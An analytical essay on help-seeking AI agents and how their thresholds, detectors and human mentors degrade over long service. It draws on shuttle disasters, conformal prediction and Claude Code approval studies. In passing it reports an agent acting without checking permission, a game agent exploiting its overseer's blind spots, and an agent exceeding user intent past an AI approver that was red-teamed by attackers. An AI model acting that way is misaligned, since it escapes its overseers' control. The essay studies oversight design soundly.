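An AI might be better than people at noticing slow change. Nobody remembers how a hospital worked a hundred years ago, but an AI could compare this year's cases with its oldest records and describe the differences, even if no two consecutive years differed much. This would also help in the earlier example, where situations drift by 0.02 a year, as long as the AI kept the original examples separate from later ones. Researchers would have to test whether models make such comparisons reliably, and the records would have to include whatever turned out to matter.

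Language also has limits, because a model can describe something unprecedented only by comparing it with things it knows, and the comparison may leave out the dangerous part. Broad knowledge also helps only if the agent uses it at the right moment. In *When to ASK* (2026), a trained agent consults a language model whenever it is uncertain. An agent that ran confidently past the coin would never consult the language model, even if the language model understood coins well.

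Finally, a correct description doesn't ensure that the AI asks for help. Plaut reports that explicit instructions about when to quit make language-model agents safer, so agents may fail to ask partly because developers haven't told them what to do when they have doubts. But Claude Opus 4.7 had no doubt that its target was real, and it failed to check whether it had permission.

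## Whether the threshold for asking stays where it was set

A threshold can stay at 0.5 for a century while the cases the AI handles without asking become much stranger. Nobody has run a help-seeking AI long enough to watch this happen, so claims about centuries are extrapolations from short studies and other fields.

Developers often set the threshold once, before use. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot controller whose designers try many thresholds on a set of test tasks and keep only those that pass a statistical test. With high probability, these thresholds keep the robot's failure rate below a chosen limit, provided the test tasks come from the same distribution as the robot's later work. If the work changes, the threshold stays the same, but the statistical guarantee no longer applies.

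### A fixed share of questions

Mentors have limited time, so some designs cap the number of requests. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier robots that work within a budget of human interventions. A simple way to keep to a budget is to ask about the strangest 0.1% of recent cases.

Suppose a hospital AI asks its mentors about the strangest 0.1% of patients, scoring each patient by how many standard deviations a certain reading lies above the first-year average. If the readings follow a bell curve, the AI at first asks about patients who score above 3.09. If the average then rises by 0.05 standard deviations a year, the cut-off after 60 years is 6.09. The AI doesn't ask about a patient who scores 6, which only about one patient in a billion would have reached in the first year. About 46% of patients now score above the original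 cut-off, and the AI asks about roughly one in 460 of them. The mentors wouldn't notice the change from their workload, because they still get one question per thousand patients.

This happens only if the AI keeps recalculating the cut-off. *YRC-Bench* (2025) also used percentiles, but it took them from confidence scores that the agent produced in 64 training runs, so the threshold was a fixed number. By contrast, *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes a robot that asks for demonstrations when its uncertainty exceeds a multiple of its average uncertainty over everything it has trained on so far. If later tasks leave it more uncertain than earlier ones did, the average rises and the robot must be more uncertain before it asks.

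### A reference that moves with the world

A detector can also miss change because its designers update the data it treats as normal. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring data that change over time, distinguishes several kinds of reference data. A fixed window keeps the original data, a growing window adds new data to the old, and a sliding window drops old data as new data arrive.

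In the hospital example, suppose an alarm sounds when the average reading is 3 standard deviations above the reference. The table shows the shift measured against each kind of reference.

| Reference | Year 60 | Year 120 | Year 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first year | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| All years so far | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Ten years ago | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The alarm sounds after 60 years with the frozen reference. It never sounds with the sliding reference, although the average has moved by 15 standard deviations after 300 years. It never sounds with the growing reference either, even though that reference keeps the first year. As the record fills with different averages, its spread grows along with the shift, so the shift never exceeds 1.73 times the spread.

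An ordinary statistical test would probably detect the drift, because with 72 patients from this year and 72 from ten years ago, a shift of 0.5 would already be three times its standard error. But a test this sensitive would raise an alarm every year, for this reading and for many others that had changed harmlessly. Somebody set the alarm at 3 to hear only about large changes, but a sliding reference turns a large change into many small ones. Window length involves a similar trade-off. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that short windows are better at catching sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while long windows may miss rapid ones.

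People do the same thing. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of researchers treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. Each generation then measures only the decline since that date, and the next starts from the lower level. Pauly recalled a colleague's grandfather who was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. The mentors of a long-serving AI would presumably have the same problem.

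A detector with a frozen reference can still miss slow drift. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually falsified the velocity readings of four simulated walking robots. Detectors compared each robot's prediction errors with those from 300 clean steps at the start. They almost always caught falsification that grew faster than a certain rate, and almost never caught it below that rate. Larger prediction models didn't help, because the detectors measured errors relative to the model's usual errors, and both shrank together. However, the drift lasted at most 700 steps, so some of the slow drifts might have been detected in a longer run.

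Hong also found that no detector noticed a falsification that rose and fell in a regular wave, and attributes this to the ups and downs cancelling out. The comparison with steady drift is uneven, though, because at the same setting the drift ended up 700 times as large as the wave's peak. In a more worrying result, a one-legged robot at one rate of drift fell over after 25 steps on average, before any detector had sounded. This robot often fell over even with almost no drift, but the result shows that a change too slow for a detector to catch can still do harm.

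### Limits that relax after nothing goes wrong

Even if the detector and its reference never change, people can raise the threshold. The best-documented examples come from NASA's space shuttle. Hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets on several flights before the gas destroyed Challenger in 1986. Insulating foam also hit the shuttle on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls the process behind both accidents the *normalization of deviance*. Her 1996 book on Challenger popularized the phrase, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

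In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers weren't hiding the problems or breaking the rules. The shuttle had anomalies on every flight, so having one was normal. Damage on one flight was often followed by less damage on the next, which suggested that a repair had worked. When something fell outside the accepted limits, people thought it unlikely to happen again because the circumstances were unprecedented. When an anomaly happened often, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return set a precedent for the next decision, and newcomers who objected learned that this was how things were done.

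The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, traces how one written limit changed. It concerned the turbine blades in a fuel pump:

- At first, NASA seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine it was certifying. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure.
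- After cracks appeared, NASA allowed the blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power. This was the running time at which it had found the earliest cracks, so the safety factor of two had gone. Officials defended the new limit as conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.
- Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed.

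Officials treated the O-rings in much the same way. Erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, and he compared relying on past successful flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost after 24 successful shuttle flights. Working engineers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. If the risk was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. At the 95% confidence level, 24 safe flights rule out only risks above about 12% per flight.

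The people who run an AI would often have similar evidence. If mentors answered "go ahead" to 999 of last year's 1,000 questions, raising the threshold would look reasonable, and if nothing went wrong, it would look reasonable again the following year. The caution of Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also weakens as precedents accumulate, but its designers can use a formula to calculate in advance how much it will weaken. Two accidents at one agency can't show how often this happens, and Vaughan points out that hindsight draws attention to the failures and away from the accidents that NASA avoided. An AI's threshold is also easier to check than an engineer's sense of what is acceptable because it is a number in a file, although the limit on turbine blades was a number too.

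### Frozen or updated

A designer who wants to prevent all this could freeze both the threshold and the reference. In the hospital example, an AI that asked about every patient more than 3 standard deviations above the first-year average would ask about one patient in 740 at first, half of them in year 60 and nearly all of them in year 120. By then the mentors would learn nothing from its questions. If the AI instead updated the reference, comparing patients with those of ten years before, it would ask about one in 160 throughout, but it would gradually come to treat as ordinary the kind of patient that would have astonished its designers.

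Oceanographers have the same dilemma with marine heatwaves, which are periods of unusually warm water. *Projecting Impacts of Marine Heatwaves and Their Effects on Long‐Term Changes* (Guibourd de Luzinais, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if greenhouse gas emissions stay high, most of the ocean would be in an almost permanent heatwave by 2070, measured against a fixed baseline. Heatwaves would hardly change in number, length or intensity over the century if the baseline moved with the climate.

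They answer that the right baseline depends on which species live in the water. A fixed baseline suits species that can't adapt to warming, because 30°C harms them however gradually it arrives. For species that adapt, only a sudden departure from recent conditions is dangerous, so a moving baseline suits them better. With a fixed baseline, their model projects that heatwaves would remove an extra 1.3% to 6.7% of the total mass of marine animals for each degree of warming, depending on how well the animals tolerate heat. A moving baseline reduces the projected loss by an average of 3.7% per degree.

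The same distinction could help with an AI, though it doesn't remove the dilemma. A hospital AI could update its idea of a typical patient's age or of the usual equipment, because doctors adapt to changes in these. It should keep a fixed limit on radiation dose, because human tissue will probably tolerate no more radiation in 300 years than it does now. The designers would have to decide in advance which quantities to update and which to fix, which is hard for quantities that nobody has thought of measuring yet.

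### A threshold that corrects itself

Another approach is to adjust the threshold according to how often the AI is wrong. The leading method comes from *conformal prediction*, in which a system gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. Past cases determine how large the set must be to contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. A hospital AI could act when its set contained a single treatment and ask a doctor when it contained several. The standard version works only if future cases resemble past ones.

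Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove that condition. Their method updates one number after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the error rate the designers want, and α(t) is the rate the method aims for at step t. The last term, err(t), is 1 if the right answer was outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in the paper's main test, an error lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, so the AI asks more. A success raises α(t) by 0.0005, which makes the sets smaller, so it takes nine successes to offset one error.

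If errors become so common that α(t) falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer. It can't be wrong, so α(t) rises again. The opposite happens above 1, where the set is empty. Because α(t) can't wander far, the total of all its steps is limited, and this gives a guarantee after T cases:

|average error − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT)

If α(1) is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After a million cases, the average error rate must be within 0.02 percentage points of 10%, however conditions have changed. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed α clearly failed on them. The adaptive method stayed close to its target on all four, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

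This is a strong answer to threshold drift because it ties the threshold to results rather than to anyone's idea of what is normal, but it is much less useful against catastrophe.

The guarantee covers only the average error rate. With a target of 10%, the AI could be wrong about every patient with a new kind of implant, as long as they made up less than a tenth of all patients and it did well enough on the rest. Gibbs and Candès later improved the method by running several copies of it with different step sizes. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the newer version controls the error rate over every stretch of a given length, under mild assumptions, but it still doesn't protect any particular case.

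The method is also designed to loosen its limits after success, as NASA did by accident, until failures happen at the intended rate. If the AI were right 1,800 times in a row, α(t) would climb from 0.1 to 1, and the sets would shrink until an error was certain. Loosening the limits this way makes sense for share prices, where sets that are too large are useless and an error does little harm.

A very strict target doesn't solve the problem. Suppose α is one in a million and γ is still 0.005. One early error would push α(t) far below zero, and each success would raise it by only five billionths. For almost a million cases, the sets would contain every answer and the AI would ask for help. This would bring the average error rate back to one in a million, but it wouldn't help if the first error was irreparable.

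Finally, the method requires knowing whether each answer was right. Some harms take decades to appear, and until then the method would count the decisions that caused them as successes. At one decision a day, 1,800 successes take about five years, so the threshold would have loosened long before anyone saw a harm that took thirty years to appear.

Zhao and colleagues adapted a related method to a robot that gets feedback only some of the time. When feedback is rare, each piece changes the threshold by more. If the robot gets feedback on one case in ten, the correction can be ten times as large. They trained a robot arm to wipe a line off a board with straight strokes, and then the human teacher switched to a zigzag. The robot's uncertainty rose, it asked for more help than a robot that relied on disagreement between several networks, and it learned the new motion faster. This is a useful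 advance because the similarity-based guarantees don't cover a mentor who changes policy. But the robot treats whatever its present teacher does as correct, so if the teachers gradually became careless, its threshold would adjust to their careless behavior. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee holds in the long run, while real robots work for a limited time.

Recent work has made the method faster and steadier without changing what it guarantees. The version in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) also revises past predictions when new data arrive, and its ranges are up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that holding the average error rate too close to its target makes a method react to chance. In a million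 cases, a perfectly calibrated method with a 10% target would make about 100,000 errors, give or take 300 by chance. A method that has to stay closer to the target than this must become stricter after bad luck and laxer after good luck, even if nothing in the world has changed.

Gui and colleagues prove that this drawback is unavoidable if the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks faster than 1/√T. The 2021 method has the drawback because the gap in its guarantee shrinks as 1/T. With a looser limit, Gui and colleagues' own method uses ordinary conformal prediction and adjusts it only when the average is about to exceed the limit. In a stable world, its errors then stay about as close to the target from case to case as those of the ordinary method.

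### Keeping the old reference as well

A designer can use both kinds of reference for different purposes. The AI could compare each case with recent ones to decide whether to ask, and compare each year's cases as a group with the first year's to decide whether people should review the threshold. In the hospital example, the mentors would steadily get one question per 160 patients, and the first review would come in year 60. Companies already have the tools for this. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes a system for large online retailers that can use either a moving or a fixed reference, although it applies them to different datasets.

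Two reference points may still be too few. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that comparing with a single starting point can miss a smooth change that swings back and forth, so it tracks the largest deviation instead. If a hospital's practices moved away from the original ones and then back, someone who compared only the first year with the latest might see no change.

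The reviewers in year 60 would also have to keep the first-year reference. If they replaced it with a new one, the next review would come in year 120, and by year 300 five reviews would have approved a total shift of 15 standard deviations in steps of 3. The reference would again be sliding, only more slowly. The reviewers can avoid this by approving the present state for everyday use while keeping the first-year data for the next review.

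Retraining needs a similar check, because a new detector may give the same case a different score. Designers could save a few thousand cases that the original AI asked about and run them through every new version. If a new version no longer asked about some of them, people could judge whether it had learned the answers or just become less cautious.

### Reviewing the threshold

Periodic review by people, which seems the obvious safeguard, did not stop NASA from flying shuttles with damaged seals or loose foam. Before every launch, engineers had to defend their risk assessments in a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which Vaughan describes as formal, adversarial and open to all. But the people at the top depended on the project teams for their information, and each level built on the conclusions of the one below. An independent outside safety panel inspected too seldom. NASA reformed its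 safety system after Challenger, but later budget cuts undid some of the reforms, and Columbia was lost 17 years after the first accident.

Reviews are also weak when each one considers only the latest change. Suppose a hospital reviews its AI's threshold every ten years and raises it by 10% each time, so the AI asks less often. Each change is small, but after 300 years the threshold is more than 17 times as high as it was at the start. Reviewers who had to justify the whole change since the first year would probably have objected well before then.

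NASA tried something like this after the Columbia accident, when it set up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring anomalies that earlier engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. Vaughan doubted whether the centre would have enough authority to overturn the agency's long-held judgements while NASA was still under pressure to launch. People reviewing an AI's threshold for asking would need that authority too, and they would have to use it against a system that had apparently worked well since before any of them were born.

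## Whether people can answer what they are asked

Deferral helps only if the mentor's answer is better than the AI's own guess. A hospital AI could notice that an implant is unfamiliar, ask a doctor in time and still harm the patient, because the doctor has never seen one either. People also get tired of questions and may approve things they would have refused if they had looked carefully.

### Human judgment outside its own experience

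Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that people probably share a weakness of machine-learning systems. Human judgment, including moral judgment, formed in a limited range of situations and may fail outside that range. Dai used to think of human errors as like software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but the comparison with machine learning suggested that people judge sensibly in only a small range of possible situations.

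Even an AI that sincerely tried to help might take people out of that region. It could give them so much power, so quickly, that their values no longer applied or led to more or less random answers. In looking for what people like most, it could in effect be searching for *adversarial examples* (inputs that trigger a wrong response) and find something like a stronger version of social media addiction. It could also produce moral arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

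An AI that doesn't know what people would want may also not know how to ask them without distorting their judgment. Dai thinks an AI that worried about this a lot might be paralysed, and one that worried too little might corrupt the people it consulted. Other people's AI systems might also deliberately manipulate the mentors it consults. An attacker can easily check whether the target has changed their mind, but a defender has the much harder task of telling manipulation apart from useful information.

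One researcher replied that the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it seems. Quick intuitions probably fail in strange surroundings, but people can also reason explicitly, which has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures very close to their training examples. Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might reach the right answers given enough time and friendly discussion, though perhaps only for the few people who are especially good at it. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but sometimes both are wrong in the same direction. Dai suggested cults and Nazism as possible examples.

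Another reply was that the mentor could be someone in a safe environment, or an idealised version of that person, rather than an ordinary person in ordinary conditions. A third participant asked how people's values could be wrong about an alien situation when those values are the standard for judging it, and suggested that someone faced with two completely alien options might simply be indifferent. Dai answered that people apply their values to a mental model of the world, so they can't evaluate a situation they can't model.

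Most participants accepted that people judge badly in some situations, but they disagreed about how urgent the problem is. One thought that researchers can leave it for later if they improve safety step by step as AI becomes more capable. That is reasonable for present systems, but an AI designed to serve for centuries would still be in use when the problem had to be dealt with.

Slow change seems less worrying than Dai's argument suggests, because new mentors replace old ones. A doctor in 2300 would have trained on the implants of the 2290s, unlike a detector last updated in 2026. The argument is stronger if technology changes faster than people can learn to handle it, which Dai expects AI to cause by default. Both points are extrapolations, since nobody has observed people and an AI adapting to each other for centuries.

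### When asking stops being worthwhile

The guarantee in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* is only as good as the mentor, so the mentor must be almost always safe. A good overall record may not show whether a mentor is that safe on the questions an AI would ask.

Suppose a doctor is wrong about 1 in 20 of the strangest 1% of cases and 1 in 2,000 of the rest. The doctor is right 99.9% of the time overall. But if the AI asks only about the strangest 1%, the doctor answers 95% of its questions correctly.

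One solution is to compare the mentor with the AI directly. Ebtekar and Cohen mention existing methods that learn how often the AI and a human expert succeed, and use this to decide when to defer. Let a be the AI's chance of causing serious harm if it decides alone, m the chance if it follows the mentor's answer, H the cost of the harm and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

H × (a − m) > c

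The earlier hospital scan example used a penalty of 1 unit for asking and 1,000 for serious harm, and it treated the doctor's answer as safe. Suppose instead that the doctor can be wrong. Let d be how novel the case is, on a scale from 0 to 20. The AI's chance of causing harm is 2% × d, and the doctor's is 0.1% × d². The doctor is much safer when d is low, but doubling d quadruples the doctor's chance of causing harm and only doubles the AI's.

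| Novelty | AI's chance of harm | Doctor's chance of harm | Net benefit of asking, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04% | almost 0 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 18 |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 99 |
| 19 | 38% | 36.1% | 18 |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | −1 |

Asking is worthwhile only when the novelty is between about 0.05 and 19.95. A normal threshold has only a lower limit, so an AI that used it would keep asking the doctor about cases where the doctor was no better than the AI. It shouldn't decide those cases alone either, because it would do harm 40% of the time. It would need a fallback or a better mentor.

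The upper limit also depends on how good the AI is. If a later version halves its chance of harm to 1% × d while the doctor stays the same, asking stops being worthwhile once d reaches about 9.9. If an AI improved for a century, asking its mentors could stop being worthwhile, starting with the more unusual cases.

These numbers are invented, and the upper limit exists only because the doctor's errors grow faster than the AI's. If the doctor were always half as likely as the AI to cause harm, asking would be worthwhile at every level of novelty above 0.1. Nobody knows which pattern would hold for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The methods that compare success rates need a record of both parties' successes, and no such record exists for something unprecedented.

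Wrong answers can also spread. If the AI reuses answers, a mistake about one implant could affect every later patient with a similar one.

Adding mentors improves Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which learns to do about as well as its best mentor, but it also weakens the agent's safety guarantee. The agent is only guaranteed not to cause an event before at least one mentor has. If each of 100 mentors independently had a 1% chance of ever causing some disaster, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Once one had, the guarantee would no longer cover that disaster.

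On the other hand, the mentor's job is easier in their design than in one where people must spot and block every dangerous action, because the mentor only has to know one safe thing to do. A doctor who doesn't know whether a scan would heat an unfamiliar implant may still know a safe way to examine the patient without the scan.

### Questions that people stop reading

Hospital monitors can sound so often without good reason that nurses begin to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Something similar seems to happen to users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. For a long time, it asked their permission by default before running commands.

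Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people were careless. But about 62% of users had at some point turned the permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

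A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

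The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result when announcing a product that replaces these requests. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and 50 requests is not many for someone whose job is to answer an AI's questions.

If attention falls this quickly, lowering the threshold for asking may achieve very little. Suppose an AI asks 10 questions in a session, which include 60% of the dangerous cases. If the mentor catches 17% of those, that is about 10% of all the dangerous cases. If the AI instead asks 100 questions, which include all the dangerous cases, and the mentor catches 17% in the first half and 5% in the second, the mentor catches 11% overall, or about one more dangerous case in a hundred for ten times as many questions.

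People also pay more attention to some questions than to others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of the rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. They still suggest a mentor would do better with a few questions about what the AI intends to do than with hundreds about single steps.

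People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users were still supervising, but had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

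Stepping in afterwards works well when someone can see the problem in time and undo it. Only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using Anthropic's models through its public interface appeared to be irreversible. But the theoretical papers are about irreparable errors, and for those, stepping in afterwards would be too late.

The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. This is some evidence that it could tell when it was uncertain, although Anthropic warns that it may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions. In a sample of these stops, the agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval or confirmation in only 11%.

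### The cost of watching everything

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives some of the earliest figures on the human labour involved. The team wanted an AI to learn Atari games without a single catastrophic mistake, such as moving its paddle into a forbidden zone in Pong. Two of the researchers watched every frame of the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, replacing catastrophic actions with safe ones. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions and take over from them.

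This prevented every catastrophe in two of the three games. To estimate what it would cost elsewhere, the researchers multiplied three numbers:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the overseers spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, saw one attempt to enter the forbidden zone in every 166 observations, and needed 120 examples of such attempts, which comes to about four and a half hours. The time was short because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it tried only once in about 100,000 observations. If it had been that safe from the start, the overseers would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has many rooms that take an agent a long time to reach, the researchers estimated at least a year.

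The safer an AI becomes, the longer people have to watch it before they see anything go wrong. An AI that asks for help removes most of this work, because people don't have to watch it in familiar situations. Saunders and colleagues suggested this, but pointed out that the method for deciding when to call a human must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

The overseers made mistakes too. In the third game, *Road Runner*, an early version of the Blocker let through far too many deaths. The researchers went back over the 20,000 frames in its training data, spent 20 minutes correcting their own labels and trained it again. The death rate fell to a twentieth of its earlier level. It is encouraging that such a small correction helped so much, but the result also shows how much damage a few wrong answers can do when a machine learns from them.

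People also couldn't safely stop supervising the agent once it had learned to avoid the forbidden move. In Pong, it still attempted the move about once in every 100 games, apparently because it kept forgetting how bad the move was. The rate fell only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning. An AI that continued to learn for centuries might have the same problem, though newer training methods may reduce forgetting.

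The experiments also included only catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment by moving the paddle away. The overseers didn't need any skill at the games. Many of the harms that matter over centuries would be harder to stop, because the decisive mistake might come decades before anyone could see the result.

### AI advisers

An AI adviser could help mentors. It could explain what an unfamiliar implant does, find the most similar past cases and list what might go wrong, and the doctor would still decide. People may be able to cope with unfamiliar situations because they can reason explicitly, and good advice would give them more to reason about in the time they have.

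The main risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. If the doctor always follows the adviser, the hospital is relying on the adviser's judgment. Dai's worry about persuasive but wrong arguments also applies, especially if the agent that proposes the scan also writes the advice.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' decisions added little to an AI model's. The model checked the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

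But the testers didn't see the AI's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether advice would have made them more careful or lazier. Anyone who read the commands could also see that they were dangerous. An unprecedented question would be difficult even for an attentive person. A test of advisers would need questions like that, with answers that the experimenters knew but that were new to both the people and the adviser.

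### AI mentors trained on human answers

An AI could also replace the human mentor for most questions. It wouldn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment the AI's performance didn't change with session length. It could answer far more questions than people could. It would be closer to the fixed mentor that the similarity-based theorems assume, because its makers can freeze its policy, unlike a person's.

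Plaut objects that a supervising AI can misgeneralise too, and *Road Runner* is a good example. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The early Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its enemy in the top right-hand corner of the screen. The Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger because this position looked unlike its training examples. Deaths then rose almost to the level of an agent with no overseer.

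The agent tried things at random and kept doing what earned points. This amounted to searching for the Blocker's mistakes, although the agent wasn't trying to deceive the Blocker. An agent in service for centuries would have much longer to search.

In Pong, where the forbidden zone was simple, the same kind of Blocker worked perfectly. It stopped an agent that researchers had rewarded for entering the zone. AI mentors may therefore be reliable for dangers that are easy to recognise, but less reliable for varied ones.

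More recent AI approvers are much more capable, but still make mistakes. The one that Anthropic built for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Later, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the approver with artificial examples. After Anthropic gave the approver more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. AI mentors can improve, but in this case people had to find the failures first.

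An AI mentor gives less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent is wrong in 10% of new situations and the mentor misses 11% of errors. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, an error goes uncaught in about 1.1% of new situations. If both AIs learned from the same data and misunderstand the same things, the figure could be close to 10%.

A sensible compromise is for the AI mentor to answer routine questions and pass the rest to people. Claude Code does a version of this, returning to human approvals after the AI approver has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. This is consistent with its testers' poor results, since someone who reviews one important change a day may be much more careful than someone on their fiftieth request. But the AI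 mentor has to recognise which questions are beyond it, just as the agent did.

### Standing bodies and their precedents

The hardest questions could go to a permanent body similar to a court. Its members would have weeks instead of a minute to consider a question, could hear from experts and opponents, and would publish their reasons. Each ruling would then guide the AI in similar cases, and the AI could learn from the published reasons what to look for in implants that nobody has invented yet.

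A panel can also be more reliable than any one member. If nine members are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if each is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is less reliable than a single member. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 73% of the time. If Dai is right about human judgment in very unfamiliar situations, a larger panel might only make the wrong answer look more authoritative. Its members would need to be able to say that they don't know, so that the AI could fall back on something safe.

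Precedents would help keep answers consistent when members retired, but they could also preserve old mistakes. A court can overturn a ruling, and over centuries it would have to, but the similarity-based theorems don't cover a mentor who does this. Designers could have the AI record which ruling each decision relied on. If the body overturned a fifty-year-old ruling on implants, the AI could stop using every answer it had derived from that ruling and ask about those cases again, although this might give the mentors thousands of questions in one day.

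## What the AI does while it waits, or when nobody answers

Mentors need time to answer, and sometimes they never do. Plaut wants the agent to act cautiously until help arrives, either by doing nothing or by following a fallback policy. This is easy for the coffee robot, because the vase stays where it is if the robot doesn't move its arm. It is harder for an AI that runs a power grid, because supply has to match demand every second, even while the AI waits for an answer.

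### Four fallbacks on a power grid

Suppose the AI sets the output of every power station in a region. One evening, demand follows a pattern the AI has never seen. It asks the operators what to do and gets no reply.

The AI could do nothing and send no new instructions while it waits. That is safe when the surroundings are stable and nobody depends on its next action. But on a power grid, demand keeps rising as people come home. Once demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls. If the frequency falls far enough, protective equipment disconnects power stations to prevent damage, which reduces supply and can spread the failure.

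An orderly stop brings the system to a state that needs no more control, as when a car pulls over and parks. Stopping this way is safe if such a state exists and the AI can reach it in time. A power grid reaches one when all the power is shut off, but then hospitals lose their supply, and restarting a whole grid can take many hours or days.

The AI could also continue on the last course that people approved. Under US aviation rules, a pilot who loses radio contact in cloud must keep to the last route that controllers assigned. This works because the controllers know the rule and can keep other aircraft out of the way. The grid AI could follow the last schedule that the operators approved. If demand exceeds that schedule by another 1% every five minutes, and automatic reserves can cover 3%, the operators have fifteen minutes to reply. An old schedule is also least likely to match demand on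 an unusual evening, when the AI most needs it.

Finally, the AI could take only reversible steps, such as raising a station's output slightly. This is safe if the AI can undo the effects as well as the step itself. If it cuts off a district for an hour, it can easily restore the power, but somebody there who depended on a home ventilator may have died. Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible", because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. For example, a power company could compensate a bakery for a spoiled batch of bread.

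A sensible design would combine these. The AI could keep to the schedule and make small adjustments for fifteen minutes, then cut power to districts in an order the operators chose beforehand. Each step still carries some risk. Plaut accepts that some risks are necessary and would leave them to a supervisor. If no supervisor answers, the AI has to rely on a choice its designers made in advance, for conditions they could only partly foresee. The Golden Handcuffs agent has the same problem, because its guarantee assumes that a mentor is always there to take control.

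### A city full of waiting cars

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the already heavy congestion.

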